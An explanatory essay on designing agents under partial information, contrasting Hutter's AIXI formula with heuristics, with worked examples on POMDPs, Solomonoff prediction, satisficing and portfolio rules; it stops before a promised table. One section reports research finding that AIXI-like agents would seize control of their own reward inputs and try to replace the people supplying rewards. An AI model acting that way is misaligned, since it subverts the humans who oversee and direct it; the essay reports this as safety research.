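# One optimal formula or many heuristics: how to build agents that act on partial information

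## Acting on partial information: AIXI, heuristics and the choice between them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Most agents of practical interest act on partial information. For example, a delivery robot cannot see round the next corner, and a card player cannot see the other hands. Researchers disagree about how to design an agent that can do this across many kinds of task. Some start from a single formal definition of optimal behaviour and treat working agents as approximations to it. The best-known such definition is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Others build agents from heuristics, which are rules that need little computation and work well in many cases, and add more rules as they discover failures. The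 disagreement matters for safety as well as performance, because people have different grounds for trusting an agent based on a formula than one based on a collection of rules.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

Both camps can describe the agent's situation in the same way. In each cycle of interaction, the agent chooses an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess game in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history, and the agent's task is to follow a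 policy that collects as much total reward as possible over its lifetime. Many treatments discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle, which keeps the total finite when the lifetime has no end.

The reward comes from outside the agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains this by noting that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and that they want to dictate what counts as good. But such an agent pursues the reward it receives, whether or not that reward matches what its designer intended.

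### Two kinds of ignorance

An agent that knows its environment's laws and sees its full state only has to compute the best action. In chess and Go, for example, a player with infinite computing power could enumerate the whole game tree and choose the best move, as Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, a set of browser demonstrations of AIXI and its relatives. Outside such games, an agent may lack two kinds of information. It may not see the full state, as when a robot has a map of a building but doesn't know which corridor it is in. Or it may not know the laws, as when the robot has no map and doesn't know how far its wheels will carry it.

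A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem with only the first kind of ignorance. The designer specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state after each action, the probability of each observation, and the expected reward for each action in each state. The agent knows all of this but not the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the POMDP as a planning problem in which the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the world.

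Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. It revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way. A robot that starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal should assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to squares one, two and four. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The belief state contains everything in the history that bears on the future, so an agent with correct beliefs can forget the rest.

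Their other example has become standard. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After a door opens, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues. With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of −45. After one sound, opening the other door still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth about +6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal long-run policy, which is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent listens because doing so leads to more reward, and the mathematics doesn't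 treat gathering information as a special kind of action.

The second kind of ignorance can be turned into the first. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on either 5% or 30% of moves and nobody knows which. The designer can treat the slip rate as a hidden part of the state that never changes, and the robot will refine its belief about the rate as it drives. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) sets out this construction for any finite set of candidate laws. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) likewise notes that problems with unknown transition laws can be treated as POMDPs, although their uncertainty usually comes from the laws and not from an inability to observe the state.

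An agent may face both kinds of ignorance together. In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) built a model in which the agent learns the laws, tracks the hidden state and plans at the same time. They derived exact algorithms for it but judged them intractable for all practical purposes, because the enlarged state space can be infinite, so most of their paper concerns approximations. Another difficulty is that someone must list the candidate laws before any computation can begin.

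### How AIXI works

AIXI removes the need to choose a list of environments by including every one that a computer could simulate. In his 2003 paper, Hutter argued that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state precisely. He suggested AIXI as the missing definition.

Each candidate environment is a program *q* that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The programs run on a universal Turing machine *U*, which, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, is an idealised computer that can imitate any other when given the right initial code. The program's working memory holds any hidden state of the environment, so the designer does not have to name the states in advance. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent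 to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. The set of programs therefore covers ignorance of both the environment's state and its laws.

The agent next needs a prior, the weights it gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin once per bit. A three-bit program therefore gets 1/8, and each extra bit halves the weight. These weights form the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It favours simple environments without ruling out any computable one. Hutter credits the preference for simplicity to Ockham and the principle of keeping every consistent hypothesis to Epicurus.

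The agent then learns by eliminating programs. After each cycle, it discards every program that would have printed something other than what it actually observed, then divides each remaining weight by their total to turn the weights into probabilities. In the equivalent version with probabilistic environments, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest observation and reward, and rescales, so an environment can lose weight without being eliminated. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this second version to define AIXI compactly as the optimal policy in a single mixture environment, which is the weighted sum of all the environments.

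What remains is planning. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* builds up the procedure from a small game tree with two moves. One starts at the far end of the tree, averages over the outcomes the agent cannot control, and keeps the action with the best average. One then moves a layer up and does the same again, until only the present choice is left. An expectation appears wherever the environment moves and a maximum wherever the agent does. With all the parts in place, the action that AIXI takes in cycle *k* is

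$$
a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}
$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for an action, an observation and a reward, *k* is the present cycle and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. The rightmost sum takes one sequence of actions, observations and rewards, from cycle 1 to cycle *m*, and adds up the weights of all programs *q* that produce exactly those observations and rewards when *U* runs them on those actions. Cycles 1 to *k* − 1 are the real history and the rest is one possible future, so a program that does not reproduce the history contributes nothing. The square bracket contains the total reward in that future. The sum over *o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>* covers every observation and reward the environment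 might return in the last cycle, and max over *a<sub>m</sub>* takes the value of the best last action. The dots stand for the same two operations in each earlier cycle, back to the present. At the far left, "arg max" returns the best present action rather than its value. The weights do not add up to one, but dividing them all by the same total would not change the choice of action.

AIXI is optimal in a narrow sense. As *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any particular environment, another agent may well do better. AIXI is also incomputable, so any agent that actually runs can at most approximate it.

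### A worked example with two doors

For example, suppose an agent stands before two doors and only two programs still fit its history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits. (In fact, infinitely many programs fit any history.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. The longer program swaps these rewards. Opening a door ends the game, but the agent may look behind the doors first. Looking shows which door has the reward and subtracts 0.1 from the agent's total.

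Without looking, opening the left door is worth 0.8 and opening the right door is worth 0.2. Looking eliminates one of the programs, so the agent can then open the door with the reward. That plan is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent looks first.

The example also shows why the maxima and the sums must alternate. In the plan that begins with a look, the agent chooses a door after the observation, so its choice can depend on what it observes. If the formula took both maxima first and averaged afterwards, the agent would have to choose a door before looking. The best it could then expect from looking is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so looking would seem a waste. As in the tiger problem, the agent has no separate drive to explore. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a general feature of AIXI, which explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later and stops once it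 is certain enough.

A simpler agent uses no programs or weights and follows the rule "always look first". If looking reduces the reward by 0.1, the rule earns 0.9 on average, the same as the formula, with no calculation. If looking reduces it by 0.3, the rule earns 0.7, while the formula switches to opening the left door and earns 0.8. The formula earns more than the rule once the reduction exceeds 0.2, the probability that the left door is the wrong one.

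The rule may fail even if the penalty for looking stays the same. If the longer program had 8 bits instead of 5, the left door would hold the reward with probability 32/33, or about 0.97. Looking would still be worth 0.9, but opening the left door at once would be worth more. Someone who had tried the rule only in games like the original would have seen no sign of this problem.

### Heuristics, safety heuristics and toy problems

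"Always look first" is a heuristic, a simple rule that works well in many cases but isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Ross and colleagues observe that most practical reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, relies on heuristics to decide when an agent should try something new. With a common one, called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that currently seems best, but with a small probability ε it acts at random. They criticize this kind of exploration for having no aim. An ε-greedy agent in front of the two doors would look only by accident, and it would be no more likely to look when looking was worth more.

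The same rule can be an optimal policy in one problem and only a heuristic in another. In the tiger problem as Kaelbling and colleagues set it up, the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, and "listen until one side leads by two" is provably the best policy. They also solved a version in which the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, and there the lead must reach five. The rule doesn't mention accuracy, so an agent that followed it in the second version would open a door when it was about 78% sure, for an expected reward of roughly −15 each time.

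A safety heuristic is a rule or check that a designer adds to prevent a kind of harm, usually after seeing or foreseeing that harm. A designer whose agent had opened the tiger's door after one misleading sound might add the rule "never open a door after only one sound". The rule takes no theory to write, and it is a good one when the sounds are 85% accurate. It still prevents some disasters at 65% accuracy, but it fails to prevent many others.

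Both door games are toy problems, which are small, fully specified problems that researchers use in place of real ones. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, uses the tiger game as its running example because it is simple, but acknowledges that the game lacks the meaningful dynamics found in robot tasks. It contrasts the tiger game with Tag, in which a robot must find and touch a moving opponent, so the robot's own actions change the state. Toy problems make an argument easy to check, but critics of both formulas and heuristics have objected that a design can succeed on them because of features that real problems lack.

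### The question and three answers to it

If an agent sees little of its world and has limited computing power, should its designers derive it from one definition of optimal behaviour or assemble it from many heuristics?

Hutter proposes working from the top down, first defining what the best possible agent would do and then looking for practical approximations, much as chess programs approximate a full search of the game tree. No machine can run the ideal agent, but its definition gives researchers a fixed standard for comparing methods that otherwise have little in common. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "theoretical gold standard" for a single learning agent because its hypotheses include the most general environments.

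The opposing answer is to work from the bottom up. Hutter wrote in 2012 that most AI research in computer science went this way, extending existing algorithms through experiments on toy problems, some theory and occasional real applications. Defenders of this approach hold that an agent with little information and little time needs rules that fit its circumstances, and that designers learn which rules to add, including safety rules, by watching systems fail. Present practice partly supports them. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, grant that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine.

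A third answer is to look for bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best one that a given limited machine can run in a given class of environments, and such a program may be a heuristic. Suppose the agent will play the original two-door game many times, and that looking costs 0.1 in nine games out of ten and 0.3 in the tenth. On a machine too simple to read the cost, the best available program is "always look first", which earns 0.88 per game on average, against 0.8 for always opening the left door. A machine that can read the cost should run a slightly longer program, "look if it costs less than 0.2", which earns 0.89.

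## The case for starting from one optimal formula

Supporters of AIXI make three claims for it, often without distinguishing them. The first is that the formula defines what a general agent should do. The second is that studying it helps researchers find better methods or foresee dangers. The third and most ambitious is that engineers could build a general agent by approximating the formula more and more closely. These claims need different evidence. The definition can be right even if nobody can build the agent it describes, but the second claim needs evidence of useful research that came from studying AIXI, and the third needs a working agent built by approximating it.

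### Defining the target before approximating it

In chess, a full search of the game tree defines the best move, so programmers know exactly what their heuristics approximate. Someone who writes rules for a household robot has no such reference point. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) argued that AIXI supplies one, and that solving the conceptual part of a problem often advances a whole field. One of his analogies was set theory, where the ZFC axioms removed the paradoxes that had troubled mathematicians.

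In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) defended measuring agents against a standard that nobody can compute by comparing it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random, in the strict mathematical sense, if it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. But if they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter concluded that one should define the ideal as strongly as possible and then look for better tests of it. The same reasoning counts against defining a good agent as one that does well on a fixed list of problems.

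AIXI's definition deliberately leaves out computing time. Hutter illustrated this with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The public key determines the secret factors, so the rule for decrypting a message has a short description. AIXI would therefore need very little experience to learn the rule, even though finding the factors would take an enormous computation. Hutter considered this separation between learning from few observations and computing quickly one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

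### What Solomonoff's error bound guarantees

The strongest theorem on this side of the debate concerns prediction. Suppose that some computable probability distribution μ generates a sequence of symbols, and that a predictor who doesn't know μ must give a probability for each next symbol. Solomonoff's predictor, *M*, averages the predictions of all computable distributions, weighted by the universal prior. Let *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Then

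$$
\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x}\big(M(x\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2
$$

Here *x*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the sequence before step *t*, the inner sum runs over the possible next symbols, and 𝔼 averages over the sequences μ might produce. The left side is the expected total squared error in *M*'s probabilities over all steps.

The proof starts from the fact that *M* includes the true distribution μ in its average with weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so it gives every sequence at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> times its true probability. The natural logarithm of the ratio μ/*M* is therefore at most *K*(μ) ln 2 for any sequence. At each step, the expected squared error is no larger than the expected increase in this logarithm, so the total expected squared error is also at most *K*(μ) ln 2.

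For example, if the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total error can't exceed 693. With two possible symbols, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total. The predictor can then expect to be that far off fewer than 35,000 times, however long the sequence runs. This guarantee assumes only that μ is computable, so nobody has to choose the right family of models in advance.

A designer could also give the agent expert knowledge as data instead of building it in. Hutter noted that if the agent receives relevant information *z* at the start, the bound falls to roughly *K*(μ|*z*) ln 2, where *K*(μ|*z*) is the number of bits still needed to describe μ once *z* is known. If a briefing left only 100 of the 1,000 bits unexplained, the bound would fall from 693 to 69. Hutter admitted that the line between providing knowledge as data and building it in is blurred, because the first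 message could also contain special-purpose algorithms, and it would be cheating to say that such an agent had none.

The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur, and Hutter pointed out that predictions can still be poor at occasional steps late in the sequence. More importantly, it covers prediction, not action. An agent's choices affect what it observes, and accurate predictions about the path it takes don't ensure accurate predictions about paths it never tries. Hutter wrote in 2009 that the results for AIXI were much weaker than those for prediction and that "victory cannot be claimed yet". He thought the main difficulty was finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough to be convincing but that some agent can satisfy. Later theorems have weakened the case for AIXI's optimality.

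### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

If AIXI defines the best agent, it should also be possible to say how far other agents fall short. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress towards general machines. The measure they wanted to approximate came from Legg and Hutter, who had surveyed informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

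$$
\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}
$$

The score Υ of a policy π is a weighted sum of *V*, its expected total reward in each environment μ, over *E*, the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> favours simple environments, as the universal prior does. The limit on total reward removes the need for a discount factor, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid because each choice of factor would define intelligence differently.

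Legg and Hutter applied the measure to some simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to its score. An agent that collected a tenth of the available reward in a single environment whose shortest description had 10 bits would score about 0.0001. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

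Better memory and foresight raise the score further. The crude learner can't do well in an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between two actions, but a version that remembers two steps can. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward every cycle. Sliding down gives sixteen times as much, but the agent must first climb, which gives no reward. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. The measure doesn't list memory or planning, which raise an agent's score only by increasing its reward.

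AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. This isn't independent evidence in its favour, since they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The case for the measure rests on their informal definition of intelligence and on the preference for simple environments, and a critic can accept one without the other. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

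Legg and Hutter also considered whether a definition of intelligence should mention limited resources, as several earlier ones had. They thought this either superfluous or wrong. If every real machine has limits, the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation. Similarly, nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They did regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research. However, a designer with fixed resources has to choose among programs that can run within them, and Υ alone doesn't provide a way to find the best one.

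### AIXI as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues use the measure to think about progress beyond human-level AI, which requires a scale that extends past human performance. They place artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence far above that. Their example of superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the top of the scale. Forecasters can then reason about superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from current systems, and from above, by asking what even AIXI could not do.

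One such limit is on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure, or with the finished model if AIXI is given the same training data. Even then, AIXI is guaranteed to beat more specialised systems only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

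They add that they don't use the score literally, and they acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. An incomputable upper limit also doesn't establish how close a physical machine could come to it. The limit supports the view that intelligence can extend well beyond the human level, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen or how much it will cost.

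### Finding hazards before the system exists

A complete definition lets people reason about an agent that nobody can yet build. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) compared this with Richard Feynman's 1959 observation that the known laws of physics would allow someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, though no laboratory could do it at the time. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued that AI safety needed similar foresight, because testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist. They considered AIXI the first model of general intelligence specified completely enough to support formal arguments about whole classes of future agents. They used computable variants for these arguments because no one could build AIXI itself.

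Their main example was an agent that takes control of its own reward signal. In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to avoid doing this because it would harm the agent's long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed several kinds of AIXI-like agent and showed that they would seize control of their inputs. A year later Hutter still thought that AIXI would probably not do so, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's work. The formal analysis had challenged a plausible guess by the person who knew the theory best, before anyone had a powerful agent to test.

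Muehlhauser and Hibbard described other results of this kind. Daniel Dewey argued that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. Orseau and Ring found that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random can sometimes outperform the most intelligent deterministic one. Researchers also used the formal models to look for remedies, such as agents that learn what people value instead of maximising a reward signal.

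This argument uses the formula as a guide and doesn't require anyone to build agents from it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard granted that some experts saw no fruitful path from approximations of AIXI to human-level AI. But their argument does require future agents to resemble the models in the relevant respect, for example by maximising an external reward. Someone still has to check whether a particular trained system resembles them in that way.

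### Wyeth's defence and his three tests

Legg and Hutter ended their paper by asking critics to be as clear and precise as the definition they were criticising. Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who co-wrote a paper with Genewein and colleagues, has taken up this demand. He thinks many criticisms of AIXI are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly what goes wrong. If AIXI is an excellent model in some settings and fails in others, researchers would learn something about the obstacles to building a safe superintelligence from a theorem that located the boundary. He points out that complexity theorists routinely prove results about the obstacles they meet.

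Critics of AIXI often imagine an opponent who can read its code. Wyeth replies that AIXI is incomputable and has no code, so the critic must mean some particular approximation, and the outcome may depend on which one. But informal critics are sometimes right. Wyeth at first resisted the argument that the universal prior could give influence to simulated civilisations that want to manipulate its predictions, partly because nobody had proved it, but he later found it plausible. He also withdrew his claim that his replies rebutted nearly all criticisms.

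Wyeth proposes three tests of whether an elegant theory of intelligence will be useful. He asks whether its definitions are robust, whether experience can settle the parameters it leaves open, and whether it has a continuous form that a computer can optimise.

A definition is robust if its arbitrary details don't matter. The Turing machine is robust because changing the number of symbols it can write doesn't change which functions it can compute. Solomonoff induction is also robust, because although the choice of universal machine affects the prior, the data soon outweigh the difference. AIXI is less robust, because a sufficiently bad choice of machine can keep it from exploring.

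Learning the open parameters is similar. Bayesians who start with different priors tend to agree as evidence accumulates, so they needn't get the prior exactly right. The corresponding results for AIXI hold only in restricted classes of environments. Wyeth conjectures that AIXI could overcome this limitation if it received a long record of interactions before it began to act.

The demand for a continuous form comes from how engineers train neural networks. They calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjust all the parameters together. This doesn't work on a list of separate programs, where changing one bit of a program may completely change what it does. Wyeth argues that training a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the next piece of text is a continuous version of the problem Solomonoff induction solves. He sees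 only a partial counterpart to AIXI's planning, in game-playing systems that combine tree search with learned estimates of which moves and positions are good.

Wyeth rates AIXI somewhat below Solomonoff induction on all three tests, but he sees a path to improvement. These ratings are judgements, and the comparison with transformers is retrospective, so it is weaker evidence that the theory can guide research than a method derived from the theory would be. The theory of prediction has a better record of leading to methods. Hutter credits Solomonoff's work with starting a field of computable approximations, and related ideas led to practical methods that choose between statistical models by how briefly each can describe the data. In 2009 Hutter hoped that AIXI would do the same for decision-making.

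### How far the formula serves as a blueprint

Wyeth himself thinks that Markov decision processes, a less elegant and much more limited framework than AIXI, have probably been far more useful in practice. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the full state of the world, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. These assumptions hold exactly in many tasks of interest, such as video games, and they make efficient algorithms possible. Some of these algorithms still work tolerably when the assumptions are slightly wrong, as in robotics. Wyeth adds that this may be changing as AI systems become more general.

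Hutter has likewise called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm. Many AI researchers believe that intelligence is too complicated to condense into a few formulas and comes from combining enough methods and knowledge in the right way. In 2003, Hutter disagreed with them about theory but partly agreed about practice. He wrote that designers should give an agent special-purpose methods, probably many of them, from the very beginning to keep the computation manageable.

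## The case for building from many heuristics

Hutter wanted to give agents special-purpose methods to save computation. Researchers who favour heuristics think that limits on time and knowledge slow an agent down and also change what counts as a sensible way to choose. They conclude that a theory that begins by removing these limits solves a different problem.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made this argument in the 1950s against economists who modelled people as maximisers. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a person who looks for a good enough option instead of the best one, a method he soon named satisficing. The person sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when the search drags on. Someone selling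 a house this way needs to set a minimum price but doesn't need to estimate the probability of every possible later offer.

A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon asked how well a very simple creature could survive. It wanders along branching paths and sees only *v* moves ahead. Each junction leads to *d* more, so every move brings about *d<sup>v</sup>* new junctions into view. If a fraction *p* of junctions hold food and the creature starves after *H* moves without eating, its chance of failing to find food in time is

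$$
(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}
$$

Simon's creature wanders at random until it sees food, then goes to it. Suppose that one junction in 10,000 holds food, 10 paths lead on from each junction, and the creature can make 100 moves between meals. If it sees three moves ahead, its chance of starving before the next meal is about 6 in 100,000. If it sees only two moves ahead, the chance is about 38%. Simon concluded that the creature needs no utility function, provided that its eyesight and energy reserves suit its surroundings.

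Satisficing doesn't specify where the aspiration level should start. A critic can reply that choosing it well is an optimisation problem, but the best level depends on the whole range of options the agent might meet, and the agent doesn't know that range.

### Many mechanisms and insufficient resources

Simon's creature has one need and one rule, but Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, tried to explain how a mind could handle thousands of different tasks. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a child's skill at building towers of blocks as the work of many small processes. One starts the tower, another adds blocks and a third determines when to stop. Adding a block requires other processes that find it, grasp it and put it in place, and none of them understands what a tower is. Minsky wrote that the power of intelligence comes from this diversity and "not from any single, perfect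 principle". Any one method fails on some problems, so a resourceful mind keeps several and switches when it gets stuck. He also thought that much of expertise is knowing what not to do, and he proposed processes to block actions that had turned out badly before.

Minsky offered sketches of mechanisms rather than theorems or a working general agent. In a panel discussion late in his life, he called algorithmic probability, the theory behind AIXI's prior, the most important discovery since Gödel and urged people to spend their lives on practical approximations to it. He evidently could believe that minds contain many mechanisms without rejecting a single theory of prediction.

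The computer scientist Pei Wang challenges such theories more directly. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. On his account, an intelligent system has finite computing power, must respond to tasks that arrive at any time, and must accept information that its designer never anticipated. Legg and Hutter thought a definition of intelligence needn't mention such limits, but Wang thinks a system without them could search exhaustively and wouldn't need intelligence.

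Wang's reasoning system, NARS, is designed around this assumption. It gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which is *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the amount of evidence. If a robot has found a door open on three of four visits, its belief that the door is open has frequency 0.75 and confidence 0.8. After 30 of 40 visits, the frequency is still 0.75, but the confidence is about 0.98. NARS also gives every task and belief a priority, spends more time on those with high priority, and forgets others when its memory is full. Its answer to a question therefore depends on how long it has worked on the question. Wang has no theorem comparable to Solomonoff's error bound. His case depends on good designs for limited systems not looking like cut-down versions of an unlimited one.

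### Small and large worlds

Leonard Savage, who gave Bayesian decision theory its standard axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), thought the theory applied only to small worlds, in which a person can consider every possibility before acting. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose one policy for the rest of their life. Savage called this utterly ridiculous and said that nobody could even plan a picnic that way.

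The tiger game is a small world because it has only two states and the agent knows how accurate its hearing is. A real building is a large world for a delivery robot, because people may prop doors open, move the walls or steal the robot, and no designer can list everything that might happen. The economist Ken Binmore developed this distinction in *Rational Decisions* (2009). In a small world, a person can imagine every possible future observation, ask what they would then believe, and adjust their prior until all the answers fit together. Bayes' rule then keeps those judgements consistent. Binmore argued that nobody can do this in a large world, where an agent may be consistent only in sticking to a bad guess.

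AIXI chooses a policy for its whole life, which Savage thought absurd. Its universal prior includes every computable environment, so its supporters can reply that no computable world is too large. But using that prior takes unlimited computation. A physical agent has to leave out most of these environments, and the formula doesn't specify which ones are safe to ignore.

### When ignoring information improves predictions

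The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends simple rules for a reason that would apply even if computation were free. Suppose someone uses a sample of data to produce an estimate *f̂* of an unknown quantity *f*. Averaged over the samples they might have drawn, the squared error has two parts:

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-f\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)
$$

The first part is the square of the bias, the amount by which the method is wrong on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another and is zero for a rule that ignores the data. A flexible method usually has low bias and high variance, because it fits noise in the sample as well as real patterns.

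For example, suppose two funds have true average returns of 0.7% and 0.9% a month, and that each fund's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Averaging 120 months of data for each fund gives estimates with no bias but a variance of 25/120, or about 0.21. Assuming that both funds return 0.8% gives a squared bias of 0.01 and no variance, so the expected squared error is about twenty times smaller. Averaging would need 2,500 months of data to match it. Even a poor guess of 0.5% for both funds has an average squared error of only 0.10.

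Gigerenzer and his colleagues found the same effect with a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, for instance, the rule checks clues in order of their past reliability and answers using the first one that distinguishes the cities. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, which weighs every clue, on 20 datasets. Regression was right more often on the data used to fit the two methods, by 77% to 75%, but take-the-best was right more often on new data, by 71% to 68%.

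Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark, however, because statisticians have long known how to reduce its variance. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that take-the-best is equivalent to a Bayesian method with an infinitely strong prior. In all their simulations, the best predictions came from weaker priors, which produce methods between take-the-best and ordinary regression. So a simple rule can beat a method that overfits its data, but giving limited weight to the information the rule discards may work better still.

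### Equal division against optimised portfolios

Investment is a harder test because it has an accepted formula for the optimal choice. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of average return and variance. His method needs estimates of each asset's expected return and variance, and of the covariance of every pair, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets. The 1/*N* heuristic puts an equal share into each of *N* assets and estimates nothing. In theory, having more assets to choose from can only help an investor who optimises, but *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) explains that it also means more numbers to estimate and more room for error.

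The best-known comparison is *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009) by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, who circulated a draft with detailed results, *1/N*, in 2006. They tested 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. Some models used Markowitz's method directly, while others used Bayesian methods intended to correct for estimation error, ignored expected returns, or forbade short positions, which are bets that an asset will fall. Each month, the researchers used each model to choose a portfolio based on the previous 120 months, then recorded its return in the following month. They judged the results by the amount of trading and two measures of risk-adjusted return, one of which was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

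The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets. The hindsight column shows the ratio Markowitz's method would have achieved if the investor had known the whole period's averages and covariances in advance.

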